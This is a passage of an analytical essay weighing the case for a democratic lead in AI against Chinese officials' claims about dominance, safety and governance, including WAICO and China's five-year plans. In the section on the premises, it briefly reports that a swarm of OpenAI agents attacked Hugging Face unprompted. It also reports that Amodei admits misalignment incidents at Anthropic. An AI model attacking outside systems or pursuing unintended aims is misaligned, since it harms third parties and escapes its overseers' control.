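# Chinese claims that AI is safer if China leads, and what they do to the case for a democratic lead

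## The argument for a democratic lead and its Chinese counterpart

The democratic-lead argument holds that the world will be safer if democracies, in practice the United States and its allies, reach advanced artificial intelligence before China does. Its proponents expect AI that matches people at nearly all mental work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), followed soon by AI that far surpasses them (superintelligence). They think whoever controls such systems will have great power over everyone else.

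Chinese officials, scholars and commentators often make the opposite argument, that American dominance of AI is the danger and China is a stabilizing power. If the two arguments really are parallel, defenders of a democratic lead have a problem of evidence, because an outsider who hears each rival call itself safe and the other dangerous may wonder why either should be believed. They also have a practical problem, since a policy of staying ahead may work badly against a rival who is just as convinced that it must not fall behind. How serious these problems are depends on the specific Chinese claims, which are of several kinds.

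In the autumn of 2026 American companies hold the lead that, on this argument, they should keep, though observers disagree about its size. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in May 2026 that the United States and its allies were far ahead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories were not far behind in the models themselves. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) cites estimates that America has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but warns that sources count them differently. Chinese firms do best with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* describes these as nearly as powerful as American models at a fraction of the cost. Chinese companies may have narrowed the gap partly by drawing on American models. American security agencies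 said in September that Alibaba, DeepSeek and others had extracted billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American systems. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of everyone else and that China is too far behind to threaten them.

### The premises

Two texts state the argument well. *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) is a chapter of an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the American government to treat superintelligence as a matter of national survival. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for a slower pace of improvement, which sounds like the opposite. Amodei had become alarmed because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and because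 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Yet he too says that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage that Bauschard quotes.

Put into numbered form, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever is far enough ahead when AI passes human ability will gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
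2. China is able to catch up or overtake, by its own efforts or by theft, and will try.
3. An authoritarian government with that advantage would dominate other countries and make its rule at home permanent.
4. Building such systems safely may require slowing down at critical moments, which only a developer with a comfortable lead can afford.
5. Democracies would spend their lead on caution and would not abuse the power it brings.
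6. No agreement with China can do the same job unless a democratic lead stands behind it.
7. Therefore the world is safer if democracies get there first, with room to spare.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with weapons some twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war, and lost 292 dead. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's whole advantage. He also suggests that swarms of tiny drones and better sensors could disable a rival's nuclear weapons before it used them. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* connects this premise with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough superiority for complete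 world domination, and notes that Amodei has used the milder phrase "robust military superiority". A country could have a great deal of military superiority and still be unable to dominate the world. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), argues that nuclear powers could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either country will hold a large enough lead for long enough. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and drones need all of these.

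The second premise concerns both China's ability and its will, and the claim about ability is better supported. Aschenbrenner wrote that China could already make chips good enough for the purpose, had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal the algorithms it lacked from badly guarded American laboratories. He predicted that China would make an extraordinary effort "if and when" its leaders came to believe in AGI. More than two years later, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

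Aschenbrenner supports the third premise by arguing that democracies can correct their mistakes. His case does not depend on Americans being better people, and he says he doesn't know what the right values are. A dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer need to fear a coup or an uprising, so his mistakes could last forever. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a country treats its own people and leaves open whether it threatens anyone else. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from China's surveillance state that it would try to conquer the world. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, whose reasons for worry include China's threat to take Taiwan by force.

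The fourth premise concerns safety, and it gives even people who care nothing for national power a reason to want the lead. Suppose that during a rapid acceleration in AI progress, developers need six months to make sure they can control what they have made. They can take that time if they have a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead they can't, or would fear they couldn't. Amodei uses the same reasoning to set a limit on how much democracies can slow down, which is the length of their lead. Aschenbrenner concluded from this premise that America must hurry and lock down its laboratories, while Amodei concludes that it should now start using its lead to slow down.

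The fifth premise, that the leader will use its lead to slow down, gets the least defence. Aschenbrenner offers it largely as a hope that Americans will resist a "terrible temptation". The early evidence for it is poor. In September 2026, Amodei proposed using part of the lead, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Sweta Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. If the leader refuses to slow down, its lead may still protect democracies from Chinese power, but it adds no protection from the dangers of the technology itself.

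The two writers differ most on the sixth premise. Aschenbrenner calls an early treaty "fanciful" because a country that cheated could gain a permanent advantage from a few months of secret work. Once China knows it has lost, he would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting safety rules. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by common limits among companies in democracies and then coordination with authoritarian governments, though he says the steps need not come strictly in order. He would still try to keep China behind in the meantime. China's foreign ministry responded to this by condemning fearmongering and confrontation.

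### Mirror images, self-exception and the security dilemma

Urie Bronfenbrenner's *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961) is a classic statement of the idea that rivals hold matching beliefs about each other. Bronfenbrenner, a Moscow-born psychologist at Cornell University who spoke fluent Russian, travelled through the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960 and talked to strangers in public places without an official guide. He found that their picture of America closely resembled the American picture of the Soviet Union. People on both sides thought that the other country was the aggressor, that its government exploited and deceived its people, and that the people did not really support their government. They also thought that the other country could not be trusted and that its policy bordered on madness.

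Bronfenbrenner's method was informal even by the standards of the time. He had no sample or questionnaire, and for the American half of the comparison he relied mainly on what he knew of opinion at home. The Soviet citizens he talked to also had good reason to be careful with an American. His article therefore offers a hypothesis but hardly measures Soviet opinion. Even if the two sides' beliefs matched, that would not show that both were false. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch 1982), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued against seeing the Soviet Union as another United States and counted the détente of the 1970s among America's illusions.

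One of Bronfenbrenner's stories shows a narrower habit, self-exception, which is judging an act or a position of power to be dangerous in others but safe in oneself. American schoolchildren who saw pictures of Soviet roads lined with young trees guessed that the trees hid something, or that planting them gave prisoners work. They said trees along American roads were for shade. Self-exception is sometimes justified, since two countries may differ in ways that matter, but anyone who relies on it should explain the difference.

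American officials do not always explain why an American lead would be safer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is generally more careful. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios covers in *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he names AI companies themselves among the risks. Yet he also writes that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run risks of misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) that American companies "are carefully preventing". In the same essay, he calls for a slowdown because an American company failed to prevent misalignment, and he admits to similar, milder incidents at Anthropic.

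A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to defend itself make another less secure and provoke a response. It can arise without distorted perceptions, even between two governments that both want only safety, because neither can be sure how the other will use its strength. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to AI, where the mere possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest may be enough to start a race.

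### Four Chinese claims

What Chinese speakers say about AI and power falls into four claims, which Western readers easily run together.

- The danger claim is that American dominance of AI threatens other countries or the world. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that others were using models from Anthropic and OpenAI as weapons, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*.
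- The anti-dominance claim is that no state, China included, should dominate AI. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," said Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, at a conference in Malaysia that NDTV Profit covers in *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.
- The responsible-power claim is that China develops and governs AI safely and for the common good. Gao made it in the same speech, when he said that Beijing wants AI "used for good".
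- The leadership claim is that the world is safer if China leads in AI or in its governance. Gao's next words after his sentence on dominance come close to it: "That is why China is so committed to push forward AI leadership."

The democratic-lead argument has to rank an American lead above both a Chinese lead and a rough balance between the two countries. Aschenbrenner explicitly ranks it above a balance, because he thinks builders abandon caution in a close race. An exact Chinese counterpart would rank a Chinese lead above both an American lead and a balance, and only the leadership claim does so.

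The other three claims fit a different ranking, in which a balance of power is safest. Someone who holds this view may also think that an American lead would be a menace and that China behaves responsibly as one power among several. They can consistently accept the danger, anti-dominance and responsible-power claims while denying that China ought to lead. If forced to choose, they might prefer a Chinese lead to an American one, but they need not, since they may suspect that unmatched power would make China behave less responsibly, as it would any country. Taken literally, the anti-dominance claim counts against the leadership claim, at least if leading means having the kind of advantage that Aschenbrenner describes.

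The same gap exists on the American side. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but still finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Someone can fear a rival country's dominance without being confident in their own country's.

Gao's sentence is hard to classify. He presents Chinese leadership as a way to stop someone else from dominating, which could mean that China should be ahead, or only that it should be strong enough to keep anyone else from pulling far ahead. He also isn't an official. A claim to lead in governance is even less like the Western argument, because a country can host the negotiations and draft the rules without having the strongest models.

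### What official speech can show

None of this settles what the speakers believe. Chinese censorship makes it risky to disagree openly with the government, so published agreement reveals little about private views. An official's speech may also be aimed at foreign governments choosing whose technology to buy, the public at home, and superiors who will judge the speaker's loyalty. Above all, a government gains from calling its own power benign whether or not it thinks so. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official has a 95% chance of saying it if he believes it and a 90% chance if he doesn't. A listener who initially thought there was a 50% chance that he believed it should raise that to only about 51% after hearing him say it.

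Americans speak without that censorship, but many of them have the incentive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have invoked China to win military contracts and fend off regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors while testifying about a data scandal at his company. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Some of these speakers surely mean what they say, but those who don't would say the same thing. Amodei's essay is a mixed case. A real slowdown could cost Anthropic money, which makes his fear of the technology more credible, but holding back Chinese competitors would cost the company very little.

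## What Chinese leaders and diplomats tell foreign audiences

Most of what the Chinese government tells foreigners about AI and power is in seven texts, dated from December 2021 to July 2026. Officials object to dominance in nearly all of them, and say more about China's own good conduct in the later ones. They don't say plainly in any of the seven that the world would be safer with China ahead.

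### From military AI to an "exclusive game"

The earliest text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which Chinese diplomats submitted to a UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva. The ministry asked all countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and never to use it to start a war or pursue hegemony. It wanted people to keep control of weapons and be able to suspend them at any time. These rules would bind China as much as any other country, but they are loose. The ministry proposed no inspections and no limits on particular weapons, and a country could build up a large advantage while truthfully saying it was not absolute. The state-owned China Daily claimed a larger role for China. Its opinion piece *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) praised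 the submission as an effort to "actively lead" international security governance.

Fourteen months later the ministry was much blunter. Its paper *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which China Daily carried in February 2023, names the United States throughout and has a chapter on technological hegemony (科技霸权), meaning a state's use of superior technology to control or hold back others. According to the ministry, Washington forced Japan into a semiconductor agreement in the 1980s, after which Japanese firms' market share fell from 50% to 10%. It says Washington has since put more than 1,000 Chinese companies on sanctions lists, cut off Huawei's supply of chips and spied on allied leaders such as Angela Merkel. The ministry also accuses Washington of using "democracy" as a label for a technological blockade. The chapter mentions AI only as one of several technologies under American controls.

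The ministry makes the danger claim outright here, but it describes a different danger from the one in the democratic-lead argument. Aschenbrenner fears that a country with superintelligence could permanently dominate all the others. The ministry complains that a country with better technology already holds back other countries' development and listens to their phone calls. Outsiders can check much of this, though the ministry's history of Japanese chips omits the rise of Korean and Taiwanese competitors. In the introduction to *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023, Kekenet's bilingual copy), the ministry says that the United States abused its power more boldly after becoming the world's most powerful country. If power has that effect on countries, the ministry's argument gives no reason to trust China with it either.

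In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a set of AI principles at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which sets out the principles in full, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The words "social system" rule out any priority for democracies. The ministry also opposes "technological monopolies" and "exclusive groups", and supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. A spokesperson quoted by the state news agency Xinhua in *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023) said the initiative drew up blueprints for international rule-making. This is a limited form of leadership, in which China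 writes a first draft of the rules for others to discuss.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, went further in July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a new international organization. Days earlier, Donald Trump had announced cuts to AI regulation to keep America dominant (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). Li said that key resources were concentrated in a few countries and companies, and warned that monopoly and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises" (translation from Parwaz Radio, *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens*). China is itself one of these few countries. Li also listed obstacles, including too few AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent (Chronicle.lu, *China's Premier Li Proposes Global AI Cooperation Organisation*).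 Poorer countries have these problems too, but the chip shortage is a particular grievance for China because of American export controls.

Li's remarks about China itself were friendly and vague. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that he said China was willing "to offer more Chinese solutions". Two days later in China Daily, Cao came closer to connecting Chinese strength with safety. In *Nation boosts global AI governance* (2025), Cao wrote that China, "as one of the leading countries" in AI, had helped to make the technology more secure and controllable, though this still presents China as one leader among several.

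Four months after Li's speech, the government's publicity office, the State Council Information Office, published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). In it, the office accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", which is close to what the 2021 position paper had asked countries to forswear. It promises that China will never seek hegemony, and adds: "A stronger Chinese military always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces." The office is making an unusually clear exception for China, because it calls the other country's military expansion a cause of arms races but treats China's as good for peace whatever the circumstances. It justifies this by saying that Chinese policy rests on a tradition of harmony, a socialist system and a commitment to peaceful development, none of which a foreign general can verify.

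In the same white paper, the office says that openness about "intentions and policies" matters more in practice than other kinds of nuclear transparency. So China is asking others to take its word on its intentions and policies, even though the security dilemma makes such assurances hard to trust. Americans who talk of good guys are asking for the same trust, although the United States has published more about the size of its nuclear arsenal.

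The office's account of China's nuclear weapons suggests how officials might justify a Chinese push in AI that doesn't aim at dominance. It says China had to build the bomb to resist blackmail, "break the existing nuclear monopoly" and prevent nuclear war. On this reasoning, a second strong power makes the world safer by preventing the first from acting unchecked. Victor Gao's reasoning sounds very similar when he says China pursues AI leadership so that nobody else can dominate. This argument supports a balance of power but not a Chinese monopoly.

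### How officials accuse the United States without naming it

Of the texts so far, only *US Hegemony and Its Perils* openly accuses the United States. Elsewhere Chinese officials use descriptions that fit only the United States. The "certain country" in the white paper has military alliances across the Asia-Pacific, has placed intermediate-range missiles there and has withdrawn from arms control agreements. The State Council Information Office also condemns a "small yard with high fences" mentality, almost the same phrase American officials had used for their own export controls.

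Three Chinese texts complain that national security is being overstretched, but only one names the United States. In 2021 the foreign ministry opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" without saying who was doing it. In 2023, in the text that China Daily carried, the ministry wrote that the United States had overstretched national security to suppress Huawei. In 2026 Xi again condemned the practice without naming a country, but the foreign press took him to mean the United States. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), for example, called it a longstanding Chinese complaint and mentioned it alongside American restrictions on technology.

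Not naming the United States has practical advantages. A government that buys American weapons and Chinese telephones can applaud a speech against monopoly more easily than one against Washington. Xi can also keep negotiating with an American president he hasn't publicly insulted. But the omission changes the content a little, because a principle stated for everyone can also be used against China.

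### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's specialist forum, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that he gave his fullest earlier speeches on AI to closed sessions of the party leadership, and that outsiders saw only summaries. In his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he addressed both foreigners and the Chinese public.

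In his speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems, and for always keeping AI under human control. He also spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control", which Arcesati says was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. She is unsure what he meant. When Chinese officials call technology "controllable", they may be referring to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic products. The speech also doesn't make clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way that foreign AI safety researchers do. But Xi did distinguish "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which Arcesati thinks could indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves.

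Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in the same DigiChina forum, attributes the new emphasis to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials in Beijing could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as somebody else's problem. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, China's leaders need to show foreign customers that they take the same concerns seriously. Lu leaves open whether they are sincere and whether they will act. Whatever the motive, Xi concludes from the danger that governments should make rules together, whereas Amodei concludes that democracies should keep their lead.

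Immediately after the point about human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". He was treating American restrictions as a security problem, alongside misuse and accidents. This has some merit, since a chip ban can feed the security dilemma. But every government, including China's, puts its own citizens' security first to some extent. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models. If it does so on national security grounds, foreigners who depend on those models could make the same objection to China.

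Xi said that, "as a responsible major country", China was always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI. As evidence, he cited Chinese initiatives, a UN resolution that China had promoted and the founding of a new organization. These are real diplomatic achievements, but they are little evidence of whether Chinese laboratories test their models well or would stop if a model proved dangerous. On that subject, Xi gave a general assurance that China was improving its laws, policies and ethical rules.

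He was more specific about help for poorer countries. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places in training courses and seminars. It will also develop AI cooperation centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system. The training offer is smaller than it sounds, since spread evenly over a hundred countries it comes to ten places a year for each. MAZU could matter more, because timely storm warnings can help a government save lives regardless of its view of China.

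Most newspapers picked up the line that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". DW reported it as a call for no single country to dominate. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, whom Ng and Chan interviewed at the conference, took it more pointedly to mean that China would not let America have a monopoly. Both readings are reasonable. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, observes that politicians in Washington will dismiss this kind of language but are not its audience. Most countries have no leading AI laboratory, and their leaders have good reason to fear being left out. She also doubts that Beijing would honour its promises of equality and respect for other cultures where they conflicted with its politics. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a model on its own government data, minority languages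 and traditional characters.

### Open-source AI as a public good

China's offer to the world includes open-source software. On the day of Li's 2025 speech, the conference released a thirteen-point plan, which Xinhua published as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan calls AI "an international public good", proposes a cross-border open-source community and urges leading AI countries to help poorer ones. Xi repeated the call for open source a year later. In a report, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai list open-source models among the public goods China supplies. They say such goods turn AI from a resource held by a few countries and companies into one that others can use.

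Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. An open-weight model comes close to this once it is released, because its maker can no longer withhold it. In this respect, a free Chinese model gives its users more independence than a paid American service that the provider can switch off. But the maker can still keep its next model private. The plan also promises open flows only for "non-sensitive technical resources", without specifying who decides what is sensitive.

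Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, also expects commercial pressure to move firms away from open release, because better models cost more to train and firms will want to charge for them. Safety concerns may do the same as open release grows riskier. She thinks Xi's renewed support for open source reflects a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap American alternatives are lacking. This dependence would be looser than with a closed service, but users would still build their products, skills and standards around Chinese models. A government can gain influence by supplying a public good, as the United States did with GPS.

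### An institution in Shanghai

Li's proposal became a treaty within a year. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that is meant to promote cooperation and keep the development of AI beneficial, safe and fair. The ministry mentions no power to inspect laboratories, test models or bind members to safety rules. In June, Chinese state media had described WAICO mainly as a platform for innovation and shared development (CGTN, 2026). So far it sounds more like a development agency than a safety regulator. Still, it gives other governments a way to judge China's claim to be a responsible power, since members will find out whether the training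 and technology arrive.

Supercar Blondie is an unlikely source for treaty news, but its article *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists all the founders. The list matches the regional count from Reuters, which The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) repeats. Ten founders are African and twelve are Asian, including China. The others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Some of these governments are dictatorships, but Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia hold competitive elections.

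The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and every member of the European Union are missing from the list of WAICO founders. Chen sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains. None of the Pax Silica members that Ng and Chan name (Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India) is a WAICO founder. But a missing signature doesn't always mean a refusal. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening of the conference although his country had not signed. Vietnam was absent on 16 July but signed two weeks later, together with Brunei, Togo, Iran and Sudan, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November 2026 the foreign ministry spoke of 38 founding members and announced that China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies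 Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a post on a personal page.

Critics regard WAICO as a bid for influence. Schaefer calls it an attempt to compete with Washington over AI rules and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier efforts, which mostly went badly, but she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in it. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), following the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes a push to shape governance outside the United Nations. That is awkward for China, which backed a UN route in 2023 and, in its arms control white paper, rejected attempts to replace the UN as a forum.

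Two months before the WAICO signing, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) were already arguing in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets technical standards gives its own companies an advantage abroad. Chinese diplomacy, they wrote, would make it cheaper for Chinese firms to export their models and more expensive for American firms to compete. They may be right, but the harm they describe is to American companies, and a minister in Kenya or Laos might welcome the same outcome.

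Supporters of WAICO emphasize broad participation in AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which weakens the complaint that China is bypassing the UN. He told the conference that governing AI cannot be left to a few countries or companies, and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." He called WAICO a natural development of the 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in founding it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) that the visiting leaders all commended China's contribution. Guests seldom criticize their host at such events, so this praise is weaker evidence of support than the decision to sign.

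The two readings are compatible, because China can gain influence by offering smaller countries a voice that they lack elsewhere. They would conflict if the members wanted something that China did not, such as limits on Chinese surveillance exports, since developing countries would then have a voice only if they could outvote China.

### Answers to the American laboratories

On 5 June 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to Western reports of an AI race by saying that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). Chinese officials regularly call China a major country, so her principle also applies to China.

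Over one weekend in September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development, and Amodei argued that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States. On Monday 14 September, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development, but neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in the reported remarks.

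Guo gave a longer answer the next day, Rediff reports. He said that AI was developing at "incredible speed" and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep it from getting out of control. He mentioned that Chinese authorities had just issued a new version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the UN should play the main role. The two answers are consistent if Guo was objecting on Monday to fear of China rather than fear of AI. Neither answer advances Amodei's proposal, however. Guo agreed that there was a danger and named a forum for discussing it, but he gave no hint that Chinese companies might slow down if American ones did.

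Guo did not claim on either day that AI would be safer if China led, despite having an excellent opportunity to do so.

China also agreed to talk directly with the United States about AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as Ng and Chan report, and the next exchange was due by November. Lu, writing in July while the arrangement was still being worked out, thought safety might be one of the few subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap. Private talks between the two strongest powers seem inconsistent with China's official position that AI belongs to everyone and that the UN should have the main role. They may still be useful, because the most capable laboratories are in these two countries and most members of WAICO have none comparable to restrain.

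### How often officials claim that China should lead

The table sorts the seven texts by claim. "Implied" in the last column means that officials present China as leading, or describe its growing strength as good for peace, but do not say that the world is safer if China leads in AI or AI governance.

| Text | Danger | Anti-dominance | Responsible power | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper on military AI, 2021 | implied | outright | no | no |
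| *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, technology chapter, 2023 | outright | implied | no | no |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | implied | outright | no | no |
| Li Qiang's speech as reported, July 2025 | implied | outright | outright | no |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | no | implied | no | no |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | outright | outright | outright | implied |
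| Xi's speech, July 2026 | implied | outright | outright | implied |

By this count, officials never make the leadership claim outright and imply it twice. The stronger example is the white paper, which contains the sentence about the Chinese military and a chapter covering AI, titled "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields". The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the new era* treats that chapter as an explicit statement of China's ambition to shape the rules. But wanting to shape the rules does not amount to believing that China should have the strongest AI, and in the same chapter the government gives the UN the pivotal role. The weaker example is Xi's. He credited China with uniting the international community around AI, which implies a leading role in diplomacy, but he did not suggest that the best models should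 be Chinese.

Chinese officials mostly argue to foreign audiences for a world that no country dominates, with China as a helpful power in it. American officials talk much more openly about winning. But China is behind in the most advanced models, which gives it an interest in arguing against dominance. Officials who privately wanted China to lead would also have good reason not to say so while asking dozens of governments to join them as equals. So their silence in these texts is only weak evidence that they do not want China to lead.

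## What Chinese plans and security officials say at home

Chinese officials are more open about wanting to lead when they write for each other. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which gave ministries and provinces targets for three dates. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025. By 2030 its AI theory, technology and applications were to reach a "world-leading level" (世界领先水平), and its core AI industries were to be worth more than a trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. China was also to become the world's 主要 centre of AI innovation by then. English translators usually write "primary" or "main", but the word can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles to show whether there is one such centre or several.

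The State Council said it wanted China to lead in AI because AI was becoming a focus of international competition and an engine of growth, could improve public services, and was needed to protect China's national security. It also warned that AI could disrupt employment and invade privacy, and it asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" development (安全、可靠、可控). It wanted the lead because leading is good for China, as another government might with aircraft or medicines, and its case doesn't depend on whether other countries would be safer with China ahead.

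American planners reason in much the same way. In *Winning the Race*, the AI plan the White House published in July 2025, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", mainly for the sake of American security and prosperity.

### Leading and holding the initiative

On 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he wanted China to mobilize resources nationwide, put applications first and "uphold self-reliance and self-strengthening" (自立自强). The Chinese summary adds that he told officials to face up to the gap with others and to "firmly grasp the initiative" (牢牢掌握主动权) in developing and governing AI.

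A country has the initiative if it can choose its own course and make others respond, even if it isn't first. Xi connected this idea with technological independence in a March 2013 speech, saying that "only by mastering the core technology in one's own hands" could a country hold the initiative and safeguard its security (quoted in Nikkei Asia, 2026). American export controls have made this reasoning more persuasive, because the US government can cut off a Chinese company that depends on American chips. So a government might want self-reliance in AI even if it had no hope of overtaking anyone. But chip factories built for independence would also help China get ahead, and an American official who sees them being built can't tell which purpose they are for.

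The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, guides Chinese policy until 2030, the year of the old AI target. DigiChina's *Forum: Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the United States and its partners began restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Party issued recommendations for the plan in October 2025, and their main passage on AI is about putting the technology to use. Under these recommendations, officials should spread AI through research, industry, culture, welfare and administration, and "seize the commanding heights" (抢占制高点) of its industrial applications. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes AI Plus, the programme behind this, which ranges from agriculture to "intelligent teachers" and care for the elderly.

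Despite the military metaphor, the Party is asking for AI in factories and hospitals, where a six-month delay would rarely be decisive, unlike in Aschenbrenner's race to superintelligence. But it also lists AI among the new fields in which China must build up its national security capabilities.

| Text | Chinese words | Translation | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI plan, 2017 | 世界领先水平 | world-leading level | growth and national security |
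| Politburo session, April 2025 | 自立自强 | self-reliance and self-strengthening | competition, with growth and security behind it |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | 主动权 | the initiative | competition, with growth and security behind it |
| Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | 抢占制高点 | seize the commanding heights | growth |

In these documents, officials present safety as a condition on how China develops AI, not as a reason why China should be ahead.

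### Chen Yixin's three articles

Chen Yixin dwells on threats, as one would expect of the minister of state security. He runs China's main civilian intelligence service, which also hunts for spies and subversion at home.

In September 2025, Chen wrote in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. He accused "certain countries" of using their head start to "establish cyber hegemony" (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). He thought their efforts to suppress China's technology industry and block its partnerships were the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity. He also called these countries the world's largest "hacker empire". His remedies included countersanctions and faster development of China's own core technologies. He mentioned AI mainly as background, describing it as the technology leading a new industrial revolution.

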